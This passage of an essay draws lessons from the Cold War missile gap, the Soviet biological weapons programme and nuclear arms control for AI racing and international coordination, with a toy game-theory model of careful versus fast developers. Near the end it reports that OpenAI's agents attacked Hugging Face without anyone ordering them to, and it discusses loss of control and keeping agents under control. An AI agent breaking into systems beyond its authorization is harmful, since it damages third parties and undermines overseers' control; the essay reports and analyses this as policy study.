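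U-2 spy planes had photographed the Soviet test sites but not enough of the country to rule out launchers elsewhere, and the flights ended after Soviet forces shot down one of the planes in May 1960. According to CIA's history, analysts refused to conclude from a lack of evidence that there were no launchers. This was logically correct, but it meant that only photographs of almost the whole country could prove them wrong. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and forecast Soviet ICBMs more accurately, though they did worse on shorter-range missiles. The American mistake therefore came partly from assumptions, as well as from missing evidence.

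President Dwight Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because he had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the predicted Soviet bombers. But the U-2 was secret, so he could not tell his critics in Congress how he knew. General Groves had the same difficulty with his secret uranium estimate after the war.

The first successful Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing. The first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to be a good weapon, and Moscow had decided to deploy only a few while it developed better ones. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still slightly too high. The space historian Dwayne Day argues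 that definitive proof came only with a satellite mission late that year (Day, in *Of myths and missiles*). Thielmann writes that the United States never had fewer ICBMs in service than the Soviet Union during the affair.

### Who gained from the mistake

A large Soviet missile force would have justified a large American one, which the Air Force would run. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money and made the lowest forecasts, which were also the most accurate. Low forecasts also suited their budgets, so their accuracy does not prove they were more objective. The head of naval intelligence had a record of underrating the Soviet Union and had refused for years to believe that it had tested an atomic bomb.

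Convair hoped to sell missiles, and Lanphier took his complaint to the CIA together with Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat who was preparing to run for president. John F. Kennedy, who won the nomination instead, used the missile gap in his campaign. He received an intelligence briefing before the election, but the official forecast was still 140 to 200 Soviet launchers for the following year, which supported his claim. Early in 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, and a Republican newspaper called it the "grand deception of the 1960 campaign", according to Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*. JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* includes a secret recording in which McNamara blames "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon" for the myth and Kennedy jokes that he helped to spread it.

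Khrushchev also benefited for a while from the belief in a missile gap. He boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power. The historian Timothy Naftali has said that Soviet records show a leadership afraid of an American attack and anxious to hide its weakness. The bluff was so convincing that it led the United States to build more missiles.

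The CIA's history concludes that the intelligence forecasts "contributed to" the crisis but did not cause it. It puts more weight on Sputnik and on politicians who publicly compared Soviet and American missile numbers. The agency had its own reputation to protect, but its account is fair in one respect, since nobody had to lie for people to believe in a gap. Many influential people had a reason to accept a high estimate of Soviet missiles, and few had a reason to question it.

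### What the United States built

After Sputnik, the US government began or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. It kept expanding its forces after it knew that the missile gap did not exist, and eventually had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos and 656 Polaris missiles on 41 submarines. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, McNamara explained in 1967 that the Soviet Union had few ICBMs when he took office but could have built many more, and that the United States had insured itself against that. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech, McNamara (1967) also conceded that with better information the country would not have needed such a large arsenal.

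Some of the spending improved safety. Bombers parked on airfields were vulnerable to surprise attack whether the Soviet Union had 50 missiles or 500. Missiles in submarines and silos were much harder to destroy, which gave American leaders less reason to fire first in a crisis.

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter, whose work in the 1950s had drawn attention to the bombers' vulnerability, objected that critics drew too broad a lesson from the missile gap. Wohlstetter (1974) argued that American agencies overestimated Soviet missiles for about three years and then underestimated them for much longer. For example, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written in the 1960s, raised a forecast of Soviet launchers from 514–582 to 600–700 because the Soviet Union was building faster than expected. Wohlstetter had his own earlier warnings to defend, but a government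 that assumed every threat was exaggerated would have been wrong for most of the 1960s.

### The Soviet biological programme

With biological weapons, the United States made the more dangerous mistake of trusting a rival that was cheating. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making and stockpiling such weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then expanded its programme, hiding much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. The Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

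In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident and said so in 1980, but could not prove it. Some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons.

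Satellites were of limited use because a weapons plant and a vaccine plant can look the same from above. The best evidence came from people. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Meselson then led a team that interviewed victims' families and found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

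The Soviet side was mistaken too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed in a secret American biological weapons programme until he visited American sites in 1991. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff reported in 2000 that American intelligence had used double agents to feed Moscow false claims about such a programme. If so, the United States helped convince the Soviet Union that the race was continuing after the United States had left it.

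The United States exaggerated the Soviet missile programme and missed much of the Soviet biological weapons programme, so neither suspicion nor trust would have been a reliable rule. This suggests that governments need to check what their rivals are doing, using methods that suit the technology. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit some of their missiles because each could count the other's silos by satellite, and they promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. They had no comparable way to check laboratories for work on biological weapons.

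### Two rivals, careful or fast

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2022 that governments may race because they wrongly think a rival is racing. Similarly, American and British scientists on the Manhattan Project feared a German bomb, but Germany had given up a full-scale effort in 1942. Allied investigators learned this by late 1944, but work at Los Alamos continued.

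An invented example shows how a false belief can start a race. Two rivals each want to be first to build a powerful AI system, and each can be careful or fast. A careful winner has a 10 per cent chance of a serious accident, and a fast winner has a 40 per cent chance. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a fast rival beats a careful one 80 per cent of the time. A win without an accident is worth 100 points and everything else is worth nothing, so a side can expect:

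*chance of winning × chance of no accident × 100*

Two careful rivals get 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45 points each. The table gives the other results. The last two columns subtract 50 points from each side if there is an accident, whoever causes it.

| One side's choice | Rival careful | Rival fast | Rival careful, accident costs both 50 | Rival fast, accident costs both 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 45 | 18 | 40 | 1 |
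| Fast | 48 | 30 | 31 | 10 |

Without the shared loss, being fast is always the better choice. Against a careful rival, a side gets 48 points by being fast and 45 by being careful. Against a fast rival, it gets 30 by being fast and 18 by being careful. Both sides therefore choose to be fast and get 30 each, although they would each get 45 if both were careful. Verification alone doesn't help, because a side that knows its rival is careful still does better by being fast, so the two would need an agreement with penalties.

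With the shared cost, each side does best by matching its rival. Being careful earns 40 instead of 31 against a careful rival, but being fast earns 10 instead of 1 against a fast one. With these numbers, a side should be fast only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be fast. If one side wrongly comes to believe this and speeds up, and the other responds by doing the same, each side's expected result falls from 40 to 10 and the chance of an accident rises from 10 to 40 per cent. A side that stays careful because it wrongly trusts its rival to do the same gets only 1.

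The kind of race depends on how much an accident would harm both sides. If the other numbers stay the same, being fast is always the better choice when an accident would take less than 12.5 points from each side, and being careful is always better when it would take more than 200. Between those figures, the better choice depends on what each side believes about its rival. Disagreement about AI's dangers therefore makes slowing down harder, because a government that thinks accidents would be minor has a reason to race even against a rival it trusts.

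The example also assumes that coming second is worthless. If the loser got 50 points whenever the winner avoided an accident, then against a careful rival, being careful would earn 67.5 points and being fast only 57, even with no shared penalty. Hatz found that most scholars avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race because AI has so many civilian uses, though they accept that military AI may be one. Politicians who describe AI as an arms race may make caution look more foolish than it is.

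*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a technology race between a leader and a laggard. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard will not use a risky technology until it catches up. If they are bitter enemies and the laggard is capable, it may take the risk while it is still behind.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. It also finds that rivals who learn they are far apart may compete less, while rivals who learn they are close may cut back on safety to get ahead. The Corona photographs were reassuring partly because they showed that the United States was well ahead. Accurate information about a close race between American and Chinese AI developers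 might not be reassuring.

RAND has modelled the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Its results suggest that incentives will continue to favour going faster. All such models depend on estimates of gains and dangers that nobody can yet measure.

### The Baruch Plan and the treaty of 1968

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to prevent a nuclear arms race in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the US plan for international control to the United Nations, insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto punishment of a violator. Under the plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first and then set up controls. That December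 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. In the example, the side that is careful while its rival is fast gets 1 point, and neither government wanted to be that side. The Soviet Union was also building its own bomb, with help from its wartime spies, so even a fairer American offer might have failed.

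Zaidi and Dafoe draw a more hopeful lesson. Between 1944 and 1951 influential people seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive, because the bomb had shocked them and they felt they were in a crisis. Support then faded because of Cold War tension, secrecy, domestic politics and worries about sovereignty. A shock from AI might create a similar opportunity, but governments would have to use it quickly.

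The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded 22 years after Baruch's proposal failed. In Hatz's account, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in keeping the bomb from spreading. They think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like. Their explanation makes sense, but the treaty mainly restrained countries that did not have the bomb. One could infer that Washington and Beijing might agree to keep dangerous AI from terrorists long before they agree to limit themselves.

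*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain much like the treaty's, in which a laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares others. When the rewards of being first are high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A laggard just behind the leader presumably has too much to give up, and a leader far ahead has little reason to share.

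Other researchers doubt that traditional arms control can work for AI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a set of papers from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests new arrangements such as an "AI cartel" of countries that would separate military uses from civilian ones.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rival countries to restrain each other by threats. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Their model is mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking one another because each could destroy the other in return. They call the AI counterpart mutual assured AI malfunction. If one country tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals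 would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing its data centres. They expect this threat to deter every country from trying, and they think the leading AI powers are already in this situation.

They also reject a voluntary moratorium, arguing that armed forces want the dangerous abilities that are supposed to trigger the pause and that nobody can verify that a rival has stopped. They reject a secret American crash programme because satellites could easily spot it and China would not wait for it to succeed. A country in such a race might accept a chance of ten per cent or more of losing control of its AI. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought the Manhattan Project should accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere.

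Critics have questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in 2025 that it was far from clear that sabotage would work or keep the peace. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold pointed out in AI Frontiers that rivals may be unable to see how close a project is to superintelligence.

The missile gap makes Arnold's objection more serious. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage has to come before a rival succeeds, so it depends on estimates of hidden work. American estimates of Soviet missiles were wrong by a factor of at least 35. A government that misjudged a rival's AI project could bomb a data centre needlessly or act too late. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but this precedent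 is not very encouraging, because the United States did not act and China tested a bomb in 1964.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend precautions that would be useful even if their theory is wrong. Countries would tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular actions, put data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside the data centres.

### Calls to slow down and the US–China dialogue

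In the essay where he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, Amodei also called for AI companies to coordinate the pace of progress and for governments to cooperate worldwide. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that his company, Meta, had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

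Companies face the same choice as the rivals in the example. Seven months before the essay, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This policy is reasonable for a company that expects its competitors to move fast, but it gives them less reason to be careful.

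OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its competitors. It suspended some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and in September it paused the training of its most capable models after further incidents. A company can therefore pause training on its own for a while, at least when its own systems have alarmed it. Nobody knows how long it would do so if a competitor took the lead.

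President Trump refused to slow AI down, saying in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowing never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. Amodei's plan therefore lacks the support of the government it most needs. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law, and none of them can negotiate with China.

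Trump's government has nonetheless begun to talk to China about AI. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, it announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement.

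Sharing safety methods could be a first step, though the nuclear record suggests that it is hard. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. For complex technologies, the two sides had to work closely together and trust each other, because explaining a safeguard could reveal secrets about the weapon it protected. A company that explained how it keeps an AI agent under control might likewise reveal how the agent works.

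The incident channel needs less trust and may be useful sooner. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone ordering them to. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company in the same way, Beijing could easily mistake this for a deliberate attack, especially if it already expected sabotage. A prompt explanation could prevent retaliation, but only if Beijing believed it. Beijing is more likely to believe it if American officials can supply records of what the agents did and let Chinese specialists check them.
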